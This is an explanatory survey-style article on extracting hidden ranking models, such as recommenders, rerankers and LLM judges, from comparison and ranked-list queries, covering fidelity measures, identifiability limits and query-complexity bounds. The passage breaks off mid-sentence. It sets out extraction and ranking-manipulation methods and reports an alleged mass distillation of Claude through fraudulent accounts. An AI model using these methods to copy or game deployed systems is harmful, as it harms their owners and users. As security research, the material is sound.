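# Extracting a hidden model through comparison and ranking queries

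## What does it mean to extract a model through its rankings?

Model extraction means reconstructing a machine-learning model from its outputs. An outsider sends inputs to a company's deployed model, records the outputs, and uses both to build a second model that behaves like the first. The outsider never sees the deployed model's parameters (the numbers set during training) or its training data, so it is called the *hidden model*. The outsider's copy is called the *surrogate*. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the two models the target and the substitute, and security researchers often call the hidden model the victim.

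Early research mostly concerned classifiers, which assign an input to one of a few categories, such as spam and not spam. Many deployed systems rank things instead. An online shop lists ten products, a search engine orders documents, and a language model picks the better of two essays. These systems usually have a *hidden score function*, which explicitly or implicitly gives each item a number to sort by. Users see the order but seldom the numbers. An outsider who wants to rebuild the model has to infer the numbers from the order, and how much they can infer depends first on how much information a single answer contains.

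### What one answer contains

In a *comparison query*, the outsider shows the hidden model two items and learns which one it ranks higher. This is the smallest useful answer the outsider can get. A common example of such a model is the *LLM judge*, a large language model (LLM) prompted to assess other texts. It reads a question and two candidate replies and names the better one. Developers use LLM judges because human graders cost far more. Unless the judge can also declare a tie, its answer gives at most one bit of information.

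A recommender returns more than a choice between two items. It answers a *ranked-list query* with the top of an ordering, usually without scores. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) studied recommenders that take the sequence of items a user has clicked on and return the 100 items most likely to come next. The smallest catalogue in the study held 3,416 films. An ordered top-ten list from that catalogue takes about 117 bits to write down, so a list can in principle carry over a hundred times as much information as a choice between two items. In practice it carries much less, because lists for similar users overlap. The outsider also learns only that the other 3,406 films ranked below the top ten.

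Some services return a full ordering. A reranking service, which developers use to refine a search engine's initial results, takes a query and several documents and returns all the documents in order of relevance. A ranking of five documents gives the order of ten pairs. An LLM judge can rank a set of replies in the same way. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this listwise judging, as distinct from pairwise judging (choosing between two replies) and pointwise judging (grading one).

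That grade, or *pointwise score*, is what a *reward model* produces. Developers train a reward model on human preferences and then use its scores to train other models. Sun and colleagues give the usual training objective. For a question q, a preferred reply a⁺ and a rejected reply a⁻, training minimises the average of

−log σ(R(q, a⁺) − R(q, a⁻)),

where R is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference of their scores, passed through the logistic function. Note what this implies: the ordinary, legitimate way to build a reward model is already to reconstruct a score function from a pile of choices. An outsider who sends comparison queries to a hidden model is doing much the same statistics, with the model in the place of the human raters.

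Scores can always be sorted into a ranking, but the ranking alone is not enough to recover the scores. A prompted judge's scores may also imply different choices from the ones it makes when comparing items directly. Sun and colleagues found that choices derived from a judge's scores matched its direct choices about 89 percent of the time.

Researchers tend to call all of these interfaces "black-box". *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attack studies, objects that the term hides too much, and separates what the outsider knows about the model from what the service returns. A service can keep every parameter secret and still return the gradient with each answer (how much the output would move if each input feature moved slightly). If the model is linear, one gradient reveals all its weights, while a comparison query yields one bit.

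### What counts as a copy, and who wants one

A result about one kind of copying can be useless for another. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) ranked the possible goals from strictest to loosest. The strictest is recovering the exact parameters. For the common type of neural network they consider, this is impossible from the network's answers alone, because doubling the weights and bias that feed a neuron and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves every output unchanged. The answers can at most identify the whole family of networks that behave the same way.

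A member of that family is *functionally equivalent* to the hidden model, meaning that it gives the same answer to every possible input. A functionally equivalent surrogate for a ranker would put every possible set of items in the same order as the hidden model. Jagielski and colleagues show that extracting such a surrogate can also be infeasible in the worst case. They construct two-layer networks whose output is zero on all but a tiny part of the input space. Even an outsider who sees the raw numerical outputs needs a number of queries exponential in the network's width just to find the part where the output is nonzero.

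So most work has a weaker goal. *Fidelity* is how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the hidden model, right or wrong, on the inputs that matter to the outsider. *Task accuracy* is how often the surrogate is right. The two measures conflict whenever the hidden model makes mistakes, because repeating a mistake raises fidelity but lowers accuracy.

Yue and colleagues trained a surrogate of a computer-game recommender on the lists it returned for random sequences of games. They then tested both models on real users, having each model rank the game a user turned to next among 100 others. The hidden model placed that game in the top ten 84.6 percent of the time, and the surrogate did so 83.8 percent of the time. Yet the two models ranked the same game first only 19.9 percent of the time, and their top-ten lists had on average 49 percent of their items in common. The surrogate recommended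 games about as well as the hidden model on this test, but it was much less useful for predicting what the hidden model would show.

A still more modest goal is to find inputs that the hidden model ranks high. A seller who wants first place in a shop's listing doesn't need the whole score function. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues cite theory and experiments suggesting that extraction is harder than evasion, the related task of finding an input that a filter fails to catch. They also point to concurrent work by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, who used a surrogate to design inputs that fooled the hidden model, even though the two agreed on only about 80 percent of inputs.

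The reasons for extraction match these goals fairly well. Someone copying a product wants accuracy at a lower price than building or renting the original. The ability to judge is worth copying for this purpose because, as Sun and colleagues point out, it can be reused to evaluate, train and moderate other models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its language model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is an interested party, and its accusation concerns Claude's abilities in general. But *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, relays Anthropic's breakdown of DeepSeek's share, over 150,000 exchanges, which includes grading tasks that made Claude serve as a reward model. It describes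 that number as small by the standards of language-model training.

Manipulating a hidden model's rankings requires a surrogate with fidelity to the model, at least around the items in question. Yue and colleagues used their surrogates to work out how to push a chosen item up the hidden model's lists. Jagielski and colleagues classify this kind of motive as reconnaissance rather than theft, and they include attacks on the privacy of training data in the same category.

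An auditor also wants fidelity. If a regulator suspects that a search engine favours its owner's products, a surrogate that did not reproduce the bias would be useless as evidence. Researchers have also long trained small models to imitate large ones to interpret or compress them, with no adversary involved.

### Measuring the distance between two orders

Fidelity for a classifier is a count of matching labels. Two rankings can match in part, and measures of fidelity differ in which parts they give weight to. Suppose the hidden model ranks five items A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, and a surrogate returns A, E, D, C, B. The surrogate has the top item right but the other four in reverse order.

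*Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order. Five items make ten pairs. The four pairs that include A agree, and the six pairs among B, C, D and E all disagree, so the agreement is 4/10, worse than coin-flipping. *Kendall's tau*, a standard statistic for comparing rankings, takes the agreeing pairs minus the disagreeing pairs and divides by the number of all pairs:

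τ = (4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and 0 on average for random guessing. When there are no ties, tau equals twice the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, minus one, so 75 percent of pairs correct is a tau of 0.5. This conversion helps when comparing papers that report different measures.

*Top-k overlap*, which Yue and colleagues call Agreement@K, is the number of items that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. It ignores the order within each list and everything ranked below the top k. In the example, the top-three lists are {A, B, C} and {A, E, D}, so the overlap is 1/3.

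Now take a second surrogate that returns B, A, C, D, E. It gets the winner wrong and nearly everything else right.

| Measure, against the hidden order A, B, C, D, E | Surrogate A, E, D, C, B | Surrogate B, A, C, D, E |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap (same winner) | 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1/2 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1/3 | 1 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Kendall's tau | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The first copy is better for predicting who wins a contest, and the second is better for almost anything else.

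Each of these figures also depends on the inputs used to compute it. Tramèr and colleagues measured fidelity both on data resembling the training set and on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model would accept. One of their copies of a spam classifier matched the original on 100 percent of the uniform inputs but on 87.2 percent of the realistic ones. The same problem arises with rankings, because random pairs from a large catalogue mostly set a good item against an irrelevant one, and even a mediocre surrogate ranks those correctly. Pairs of close rivals are harder to rank and often matter more.

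### Why an order gives less than a score

Experiments by Tramèr and colleagues in 2016 made model extraction a practical concern. Companies such as Amazon and BigML let customers upload data, train a model on it and get predictions for a small fee, and BigML let model owners charge others for access. The attacks worked because these services returned more than a ranking. They gave each predicted category with a confidence value, the probability that the model assigned to it, which Amazon reported to 16 significant digits. The team trained models in its own accounts, as stand-ins for other people's, and extracted them through the public interface.

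One of the target types was logistic regression, which computes its confidence as σ(w·x + β), where x is a list of d input features and the weights w and offset β are unknown. Anyone who sees the confidence can invert the logistic function to get the value of w·x + β, which gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. So d + 1 suitably varied queries determine the model. For a model that sorted handwritten digits into ten classes using 64 features, the same method needed 10 × 65 = 650 queries, took 70 seconds and cost seven cents.

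Decision trees, which route an input through a series of tests to a final "leaf", required a different method. The team used the confidence value to identify which leaf an input had reached, and varied one feature at a time to find where the path changed. Extracting a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries, and extracting a tree with 193 leaves took 4,013. The surrogates from these attacks on the two services matched the originals on every input tested.

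These models were tiny by present standards. The more durable finding came when the team repeated the exercise on its own machines, using only the predicted class and no confidence values. Copying the digits model to better than 99.9 percent then took 65,000 queries, a hundred times as many as before.

A comparison query is closer to that second setting. If the hidden score is w·x + β, a full-precision score for item a gives the outsider an equation, while a choice of a over b gives only an inequality, w·(a − b) > 0. The offset β cancels, and the inequality divides the possible weights into two halves and rules one out. The outsider can keep halving the possibilities, and can choose questions cleverly through *adaptive querying*, where each question depends on the answers so far, but no finite number of halvings determines a real number exactly. Longer lists supply more inequalities per query,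 but no equations.

### A definition to hold results against

To claim that someone has extracted a model, one needs to fix how good the copy is, how many queries it took and how reliably the method works. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, put these into a single definition. Let F be a publicly known class of functions, say all linear models with d features, and let the hidden model f* be some member of it. Choose in advance an error function Err, which measures how far a candidate is from f*. The outsider sends at most q inputs, receives f*(x) for each input x, and then outputs a surrogate f̂. The outsider's method is an *ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ* against F if

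Pr[Err(f̂) ≤ ε] ≥ γ for every f* in F,

where the probability is over the outsider's own random choices. The number q is the *query complexity*, and computing time does not enter into it.

Their simplest example is linear regression, where the service returns a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d. With d + 1 queries, an attacker gets d + 1 linear equations, and solving them is a 0-extraction with confidence 1. For a ranker, one natural choice of Err is the share of pairs that the surrogate puts in the wrong order. An attack with ε = 0.05, q = 10,000 and γ = 0.9 would then use at most 10,000 queries and, with probability at least 0.9, order at least 95 percent of pairs correctly, whichever member of F the hidden model is.

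That last condition is demanding, and experiments do not meet it. They measure the error and the number of queries for the few models tested, which is useful evidence about those models but does not guarantee similar results for the rest of the class. For large commercial systems, the outsider may not even know what F is. Zhao and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing theory could not yet quantify the fundamental limits of extraction.

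The definition also assumes that f*(x) is one fixed answer. A recommender with frozen parameters may satisfy this, but an LLM judge may pick a different winner when the order of the same two replies is swapped. The surrogate then has no single answer to match.

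## What can comparisons reveal, and what do they leave hidden?

Even if the hidden model gives one fixed answer to every comparison query and an outsider can send unlimited queries, some facts about the hidden score function cannot be recovered. Statisticians use the term *identifiability* for what unlimited data could settle. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines it as whether infinite, exhaustive samples from a model are enough to recover its parameters.

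In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) conclude that data can at most identify a family of reward functions that behave alike, where a reward function scores an agent's behaviour over many steps. Jagielski and colleagues reached the same conclusion about neural networks, and the argument applies to any hidden score. The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter if every function in the family would serve the outsider equally well.

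### Exact answers give an order without distances

Here are two hidden models that score the same four replies.

| Reply | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 80 |
| B | 0.90 | 12 |
| C | 0.40 | 11 |
| D | 0.10 | −300 |

Both models answer all six possible comparisons identically, and both return A, B, C, D to a ranked-list query. But B is nearly as good as A in model 1 and barely better than C in model 2. For any strictly increasing function h, h(s(a)) > h(s(b)) exactly when s(a) > s(b), so no comparison can distinguish the score s from the transformed score h(s). Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Regression with Comparisons* that estimating a function always requires some numerical values in addition to the order.

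This doesn't matter for copying a ranking, because a surrogate built on either column would match the other model's ranking perfectly, with a Kendall's tau of 1. It matters when the outsider needs averages, for example to choose between always showing B and showing A half the time and C the other half. Always showing B is better under Model 1, which scores B at 0.90 and the mixture at 0.675, but the mixture is better under Model 2, which scores B at 12 and the mixture at 45.5. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about agents: when outcomes involve chance, knowing their order is not enough to work out the best course of action.

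Comparisons between gambles would close much of this gap. In model 1, B is worth the same as a gamble with a 91 percent chance of A and otherwise C. In model 2, the chance of A in that gamble is 1.4 percent. An outsider who found these probabilities would know the scores up to a choice of zero and unit, a classical result that Skalse and colleagues take from von Neumann and Morgenstern. This method wouldn't work on a shop's ranking system, which can't take a gamble as input, but a language model can at least read a description of one.

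### A linear score gives up its direction

The outsider can also learn more by assuming a form for the hidden score, such as a linear one, w·x + β. Suppose this score has two features, relevance and freshness, with weights 3 and 1. The outsider takes two identical documents, adds one point of relevance to the first and t points of freshness to the second, and varies t. The hidden model ranks the first document higher when t is below 3 and the second higher when t is above 3, so the switching point is the ratio of the weights. With d features, d − 1 such ratios (each against a feature whose weight isn't zero), plus the sign of one weight, determine the direction of w.

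Comparisons don't determine the length of the weight vector. Weights of 6 and 2 would switch at the same point, and the offset β cancels as before. Researchers often set the scale by convention. For example, *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) assumes nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

Recovering the direction also requires sufficiently varied pairs. If w and w′ point in different directions, there is some difference a − b for which w·(a − b) is positive and w′·(a − b) is negative, and a pair with that difference distinguishes them. An outsider who can write their own inputs can often construct such a pair, but one restricted to five existing products has only ten pairs, and many directions will fit all ten answers. If all five products have the same value on some feature, the answers don't depend on that feature's weight.

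Comparisons can only partly test whether the score is linear. If the ratio of the relevance weight to the freshness weight changed from one region of inputs to another, the outsider would know that the score was not linear. But a model that computed w·x and then cubed it or applied the logistic function would give the same comparisons as the linear model.

A few pointwise scores can supply the missing length. The linear method of Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (which assumes there is no offset) first uses comparisons to estimate a direction v of length 1. It then takes m numerical scores y₁, …, y_m for inputs x₁, …, x_m and estimates the length as

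r = Σ (v·xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ (v·xᵢ)².

Only one number is left to estimate at that stage, so having more features does not increase the number of scores needed. For nonlinear functions, the method sorts a large set of items by comparison, obtains scores for a few, smooths those scores to respect the order, and gives each remaining item the score of the nearest scored item below it. A long ranking and a handful of scores can therefore replace a much larger set of scores.

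This assumes that the same function produces the scores and the comparisons, which is doubtful for LLM judges, given the mismatch that Sun and colleagues measured. *TrustJudge* (2025) also counts as a conflict any case where a judge gives two replies the same whole-number grade but picks a winner when comparing them side by side.

### A ranking does not show the cut-off

Many services make decisions by comparing a model's score with a threshold. A moderation system removes posts that score above a threshold for harmfulness, and a lender approves applicants above a certain score. Even if an outsider has ranked a thousand posts from most to least harmful exactly as the hidden model would, the threshold could be in any of 1,001 places, including before the first post and after the last, and further comparisons will not narrow this down.

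Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, turn this into a theorem. They consider a classifier that returns the sign of a hidden score g(x), and a learner who can ask for comparisons as well as *labels*, the classifier's actual decisions. Adding a constant t to g moves the cut-off without changing any comparison. The learner therefore needs at least as many labels as someone who starts with all the items in the right order and only has to find the threshold. That number is at least of order

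(1/ε)^(2κ−2) · log(1/δ),

where ε is the error the learner will accept, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and κ ≥ 1 describes how unreliable the labels become near the cut-off. In the easiest case κ is 1 and the first factor disappears. Comparisons, however many, do not lower this bound.

Comparisons alone don't reveal the threshold, but they can replace nearly all the labels otherwise needed to extract the model. The method in the paper sorts the items by comparison, divides the sorted list into groups, and runs a binary search over the groups, using the majority of a few labels from each group it tests. For linear classifiers with d features, under some assumptions about the input distribution, this reduces the number of labels from roughly proportional to d to roughly constant, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example with a thousand posts and error-free decisions, ten decisions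 are enough to find the cut-off. A service that publishes rankings but hides every decision protects its threshold, but few moderation systems can do that, since users notice when their posts disappear.

High pairwise agreement is weak evidence that a surrogate will make the same decisions as the hidden model, because small ranking errors can become larger ones at the cut-off. Suppose that in 1 percent of random pairs, the surrogate ranks a post the hidden model would keep as more harmful than one it would remove. Xu, Zhang and colleagues show that in the worst case, even the best threshold on the surrogate's scale misclassifies a share of posts close to the square root of that figure, or roughly 10 percent.

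### Why random answers can reveal more than exact ones

An exact judge picks A over B whether A is slightly better or vastly better. A judge that makes random mistakes, and makes more of them when the two are close, gives away the size of the gap through its error rate. Let p be the share of comparisons that A wins against B, and let Δ be A's score minus B's. Under the Bradley–Terry model p = σ(Δ), and inverting the logistic function gives

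Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If A wins 73 percent of the time, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and Δ is about 1. At a win rate of 88 percent, Δ is about 2, and at 95 percent it is about 3. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in their setting, comparisons with this kind of noise leave less ambiguity about the hidden score than comparisons without noise.

The outsider needs the win rate, however, and a single answer does not contain it. Repeating the query can provide it, and the number of repetitions needed depends on the noise. Repetition can be avoided when a language-model service returns probabilities along with the text, as some do. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took a judge's win rate from the probabilities it assigned to the two possible verdicts. If a judge shows no probabilities and always gives the same verdict when asked about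 the same pair, its win rate on every pair is 0 or 1, and its answers reveal only an order.

Even exact knowledge of every win rate does not determine the zero point of the scores. In the original 1952 form of the Bradley-Terry model, each item has a positive strength u, and A beats B with probability u_A/(u_A + u_B). As Wu (2022) notes in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, multiplying all the strengths by the same positive number leaves these probabilities unchanged. This is equivalent to adding a constant to all the scores in the logistic form. The unit is also arbitrary. If a judge prefers A to B with probability σ(k·Δ), where Δ is the difference in scores and k is unknown and larger for less noisy judges, the outsider recovers only k·Δ, the difference measured relative to the judge's own noise. The comparisons still do not reveal a cut-off on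 the scores.

The scores may also have more than one free constant when every comparison is between replies to the same question, as with most LLM judges. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding a separate constant to the scores of each question's replies does not change the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Scores of 4 for a poem and 2 for a proof therefore don't show which is the better piece of work. The same ambiguity arises whenever the compared items fall into groups with no comparisons between them.

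All of this assumes that the chance of winning is a logistic function of the score difference alone. Thurstone's older model uses the cumulative normal curve instead, as if each item's score varied by a normally distributed amount at every comparison. The two curves are hard to tell apart in practice. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 88 percent of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 89 percent.

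Bigger trouble comes from noise that varies between items. In the model that *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies, each reply has a mean score r and its own standard deviation s, and comparisons alone cannot uniquely identify the two. The remedy resembles the labels that locate a threshold. Take two fixed bars, τ₁ < τ₂, such as "passable" and "good", and find how often the reply clears each. Converting the two frequencies to normal quantiles z₁ and z₂ gives z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s, so

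s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

If the noise can vary from pair to pair, the outsider cannot infer anything about the scores from win rates alone. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers a chooser whose attention to the options varies and who otherwise falls back on a default. The log-odds of choosing i over j are then mᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ) + ηᵢⱼ, where v is the score, m the attention and η the default. Any scores v can reproduce every win rate exactly if each ηᵢⱼ is set to the observed log-odds minus mᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ), so more data of the same kind or a larger surrogate cannot help. An LLM judge that favours longer replies by an amount that differs from pair to pair would create the same problem. The outsider has to restrict the bias somehow, for instance by assuming that it depends only on length.

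### When there is no single score

So far the hidden model has had a score for each item, even if the outsider couldn't recover it. But a judge can also give answers that no set of scores could produce. Suppose a judge compares three replies and produces the win rates in the middle column.

| Comparison | Actual win rate of the first reply | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 70% |
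| B against C | 60% | 40% |
| C against A | 60% | 40% |

If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no scores can match these results, because they would have to satisfy s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A). Condorcet described such cycles in elections in 1785.

A fitting program will still return scores. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, it gives A about 0.42, C about 0 and B about −0.42, which predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their *Borda count*, the average chance of beating the other items. Here that average is 65 percent for A, 50 percent for C and 35 percent for B. The fitted score describes how an item does against the others on average, and it may be a poor guide to any particular pair.

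The fitted scores also depend on which pairs the outsider chose to compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that the fit minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between actual and fitted win rates, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. An outsider who never compared A with C could fit the other two pairs perfectly, but would predict that A beats C 93 percent of the time, when the actual figure is 40 percent.

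The same paper gives a condition under which scores do exist: the odds of one item beating another must equal a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each item. Around any loop those ratios cancel, so the odds must multiply to 1. In the example they multiply to 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 20.25. HodgeRank, a method that *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) discusses, measures the departure from this condition by splitting the log-odds into a part that scores can explain and a circular part that they can't. For these three replies, it gives A, C and B scores of about 0.6, 0 and −0.6, and leaves a circular part of about 1 on every pair.

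Real judges do produce cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare the outputs of three models at a time and found inconsistent preferences on 4 to 8 percent of instructions, depending on which three it compared. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was inconsistent on 21 to 23 percent. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers, the rates were 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. All of these judges now have successors.

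Some of these cycles may be due to chance. A judge that flipped a coin for each of three pairs would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, not much more often than GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Even a judge that followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly would produce a cycle in about 13 percent of single rounds if the three replies were spaced one unit apart. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that close pairs account for most of the inconsistency in LLM judges, and argues that a well-calibrated judge is often inconsistent on such pairs too. Chance explains less of the result for GPT-4-Turbo, because Xu, Ruis and colleagues used verdict probabilities and averaged over both orders of presentation. But when they averaged the preferences over all instructions, they found no outright cycles among 20 models. An outsider can therefore often use a single score to summarize how a judge ranks whole systems,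 but such a score is less reliable for individual replies of similar quality.

Scores can mislead even without a cycle when the answers depend on something the outsider doesn't see. A recommender might have two kinds of user. For 55 percent of users it ranks three films in the order A, B, C, and for the rest B, C, A. An outsider who pools the answers will find that A beats each of the other films 55 percent of the time. But B always beats C, so B's average win rate is 72.5 percent, compared with 55 percent for A. The fitted score therefore puts B first, even though A wins a majority against each rival. Fitting a separate surrogate to each kind of user would remove the problem, if the outsider could tell the users apart.

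The other items on display can also change the answer. Search engines often avoid showing near-duplicates together. Such an engine might place page A′ above page B when it has only those two to order, but drop A′ below B once the list includes A, which is almost identical to A′. The Plackett–Luce model, the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to whole lists, rules this out by assuming that the odds between two items are the same whatever else is present. An outsider can test this assumption by asking about the same pair alongside different items. If it fails, the outsider has to recover a score for each item in each possible set, and 20 items form more than a million sets, compared with only 190 pairs.

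## How many queries does it take to recover a ranking?

Suppose that the hidden model answers every comparison query without error and never declares a tie. Noise raises all the counts that follow. An outsider can recover the model's order of five items without asking about all ten pairs, because some answers can be inferred from others. If A beats B and B beats C, a model that sorts by score must also put A above C. The share of answers that can be inferred this way grows with the number of items.

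### The counting bound

Five items have 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. Each answer splits the orders still possible into two sets and rules one of them out, so in the worst case at least half survive. Six answers can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders, which is too few, while seven can distinguish 128. In general, a method that always finds the right order of n items needs, in the worst case, at least

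log₂(n!) ≈ n log₂ n − 1.44n

comparisons. For 1,000 items that is 8,530 comparisons, less than 2 percent of the 499,500 possible pairs. If all orders are equally likely, the average can hardly be lower than the worst case.

*Merge sort*, which John von Neumann invented in 1945, comes close to this bound. It starts with 1,000 lists of one item each and merges them two at a time until one list remains. To merge two sorted lists, the outsider compares their top items, moves the winner to the end of a new list, and repeats until one list runs out. The rest of the other list can then be added without any queries. Sorting all 1,000 items takes ten rounds of merging and at most 8,977 comparisons, 5 percent above the bound. The total is this close because, given the earlier answers, the two items usually have fairly even chances of winning, so each answer provides close to a full bit. A method that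 Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 needs at most 8,641 comparisons.

The outsider can add a 1,001st item to a finished ranking with at most ten comparisons. They compare it with the middle item, then with the middle item of the half where it belongs, and so on until they find its place.

An outsider who needs only a rough ranking can stop much earlier. Suppose they sort a random sample of 99 items, use every tenth item of the sorted sample as a divider, and find where each of the other 901 items falls among the nine dividers. This takes about 3,600 comparisons and produces ten groups of roughly 100 items. Guessing the order inside a group gets about half of its pairs wrong, but only about a tenth of all pairs fall inside a group, so the surrogate still orders nearly 95 percent of pairs correctly. Correcting the last 5 percent, which are pairs of items close together in the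 ranking, takes more comparisons than all the earlier steps combined.

### When few orders are possible

The counting bound assumes that any of the n! orders could be the right one, but the outsider often knows enough to rule some out. Suppose a letting site ranks 1,000 flats by how close their publicly listed rents are to a hidden target. If a flat at £900 ranks above one at £1,100, the target must be below their midpoint, £1,000. The 499,500 pairs of flats give 499,500 midpoints, which divide the possible targets into 499,501 intervals, and all the targets within an interval produce the same ranking. A binary search over the midpoints finds the right interval, and so the full ranking, in 19 comparisons.

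*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) extends this to d dimensions. Every item has a known position in a d-dimensional space, and the hidden model ranks items by their distance from a hidden reference point, nearest first. The points equally far from two items form a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a *hyperplane* in general. From a comparison query, the outsider learns which side of that hyperplane the reference point is on. The hyperplanes for all pairs cut the space into cells, one for each possible ranking.

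The number of cells Q(n, d) follows a simple rule. An nth item brings n − 1 new hyperplanes, each of which adds Q(n − 1, d − 1) cells, so

Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) · Q(n − 1, d − 1).

For large n, the number of possible rankings grows like n^(2d)/(2^d · d!). With 1,000 items in ten dimensions, there are about 10⁵⁰, far fewer than 1,000!, which has 2,568 digits. The counting bound therefore falls from 8,530 comparisons to 168.

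Their algorithm gets near this bound by skipping every question whose answer it can work out:

1. Put the items in random order.
2. Take the next item and look for its place among the items already ranked, as in a binary search.
3. Before each comparison, check whether the pair's hyperplane passes through the region where the reference point could still be. If it misses the region, only one answer is possible, so fill it in. If it crosses the region, send the query and discard the part that the answer rules out.
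4. Continue until every item has a place.

The check in step 3 is a set of linear inequalities that the outsider solves on their own computer, so it costs no queries.

Most checks end without a query because a new hyperplane rarely crosses the cell that contains the reference point. After k items, there are about k^(2d)/(2^d · d!) cells, and a new hyperplane crosses roughly k^(2d−2)/(2^(d−1) · (d − 1)!) of them. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that it crosses the reference point's cell, about 2d/k², up to a constant. The next item has k possible comparisons, so it needs about 2d/k queries, and the total over all n items grows like d log n. Ignoring the constant, in ten dimensions the thousandth item needs a query only about one time in fifty.

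Jamieson and Nowak simulated this with 100 random points in up to 100 dimensions. The number of queries never exceeded twice the counting bound.

The d log n figure is an average over rankings, and it assumes that no ranking is far more likely than the rest. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of points along a parabola have a cell with n − 1 sides. If the reference point is in that cell, the outsider has to send all n − 1 queries, because skipping any one would leave two rankings possible. The savings also vanish when n is no larger than d + 1, since every order is then possible.

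In practice, the outsider also needs to know where the items are. For a commercial ranker, those positions are part of the hidden model, so the outsider has to substitute their own map. Jamieson and Nowak tried this with 100 sonar sounds that people had rated for similarity. They fitted maps to the ratings and used distances on each map to predict which of two sounds people would judge closer to a third. The two-dimensional map disagreed with the ratings on 23 percent of comparisons and the three-dimensional map on 21 percent. A poor map is especially harmful because the algorithm infers most answers instead of querying for them, so it can repeat the map's errors without detecting them. The outsider can guard against this by sending some of the skipped queries anyway.

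### Cutting down the possible weights

The same approach works for a linear score w·x, where each answer rules out some of the possible weights. The weights still possible form the *version space*, and an efficient outsider picks each pair so that either answer removes about half of it.

In the relevance and freshness example, the weights now add up to 1, and the hidden weight on relevance is 0.7. If the first of two identical documents gains 1 − t points of relevance and the second gains t points of freshness, the first wins exactly when the weight on relevance exceeds t.

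| Value tested | Relevance added to the first | Freshness added to the second | Winner | Weight lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | First | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Second | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.625 | First | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | First | 0.6875 and 0.75 |

Ten such comparisons narrow the weight to an interval of about a thousandth, and ten more narrow it to about a millionth.

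*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* gives an algorithm for any number of features. The d weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so only d − 1 are free. The algorithm works through these d − 1 dimensions one at a time. For each, it finds the hyperplane that cuts the version space through the middle along that dimension, constructs a pair of items whose difference is perpendicular to the hyperplane, asks which item wins, and keeps the half that fits the answer. Once the version space is at most 2ε/√(d − 1) wide in every dimension, the centre of the box enclosing it is within ε of every point in it and can serve as the estimate. The number of comparisons grows like d log(√d/ε), which is about 1,000 for 64 features and an ε of 0.0001.

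The algorithm must be able to build a pair with any chosen difference, which is easier with a table of numbers than with essays. An outsider has no obvious way to raise an essay's hidden "clarity" feature by 0.3 without changing anything else.

If someone else supplies the pairs, the outsider may never learn the weights at all. The paper's example is a set of pairs in which one item is better on every feature. With nonnegative weights, the better item always wins, whatever the weights are, so a million answers would leave the version space as large as it was at the start. An outsider who only has to predict more pairs of the same kind would still succeed perfectly. More generally, the paper notes that for error-free answers and any fixed source of random pairs, a number of comparisons on the order of

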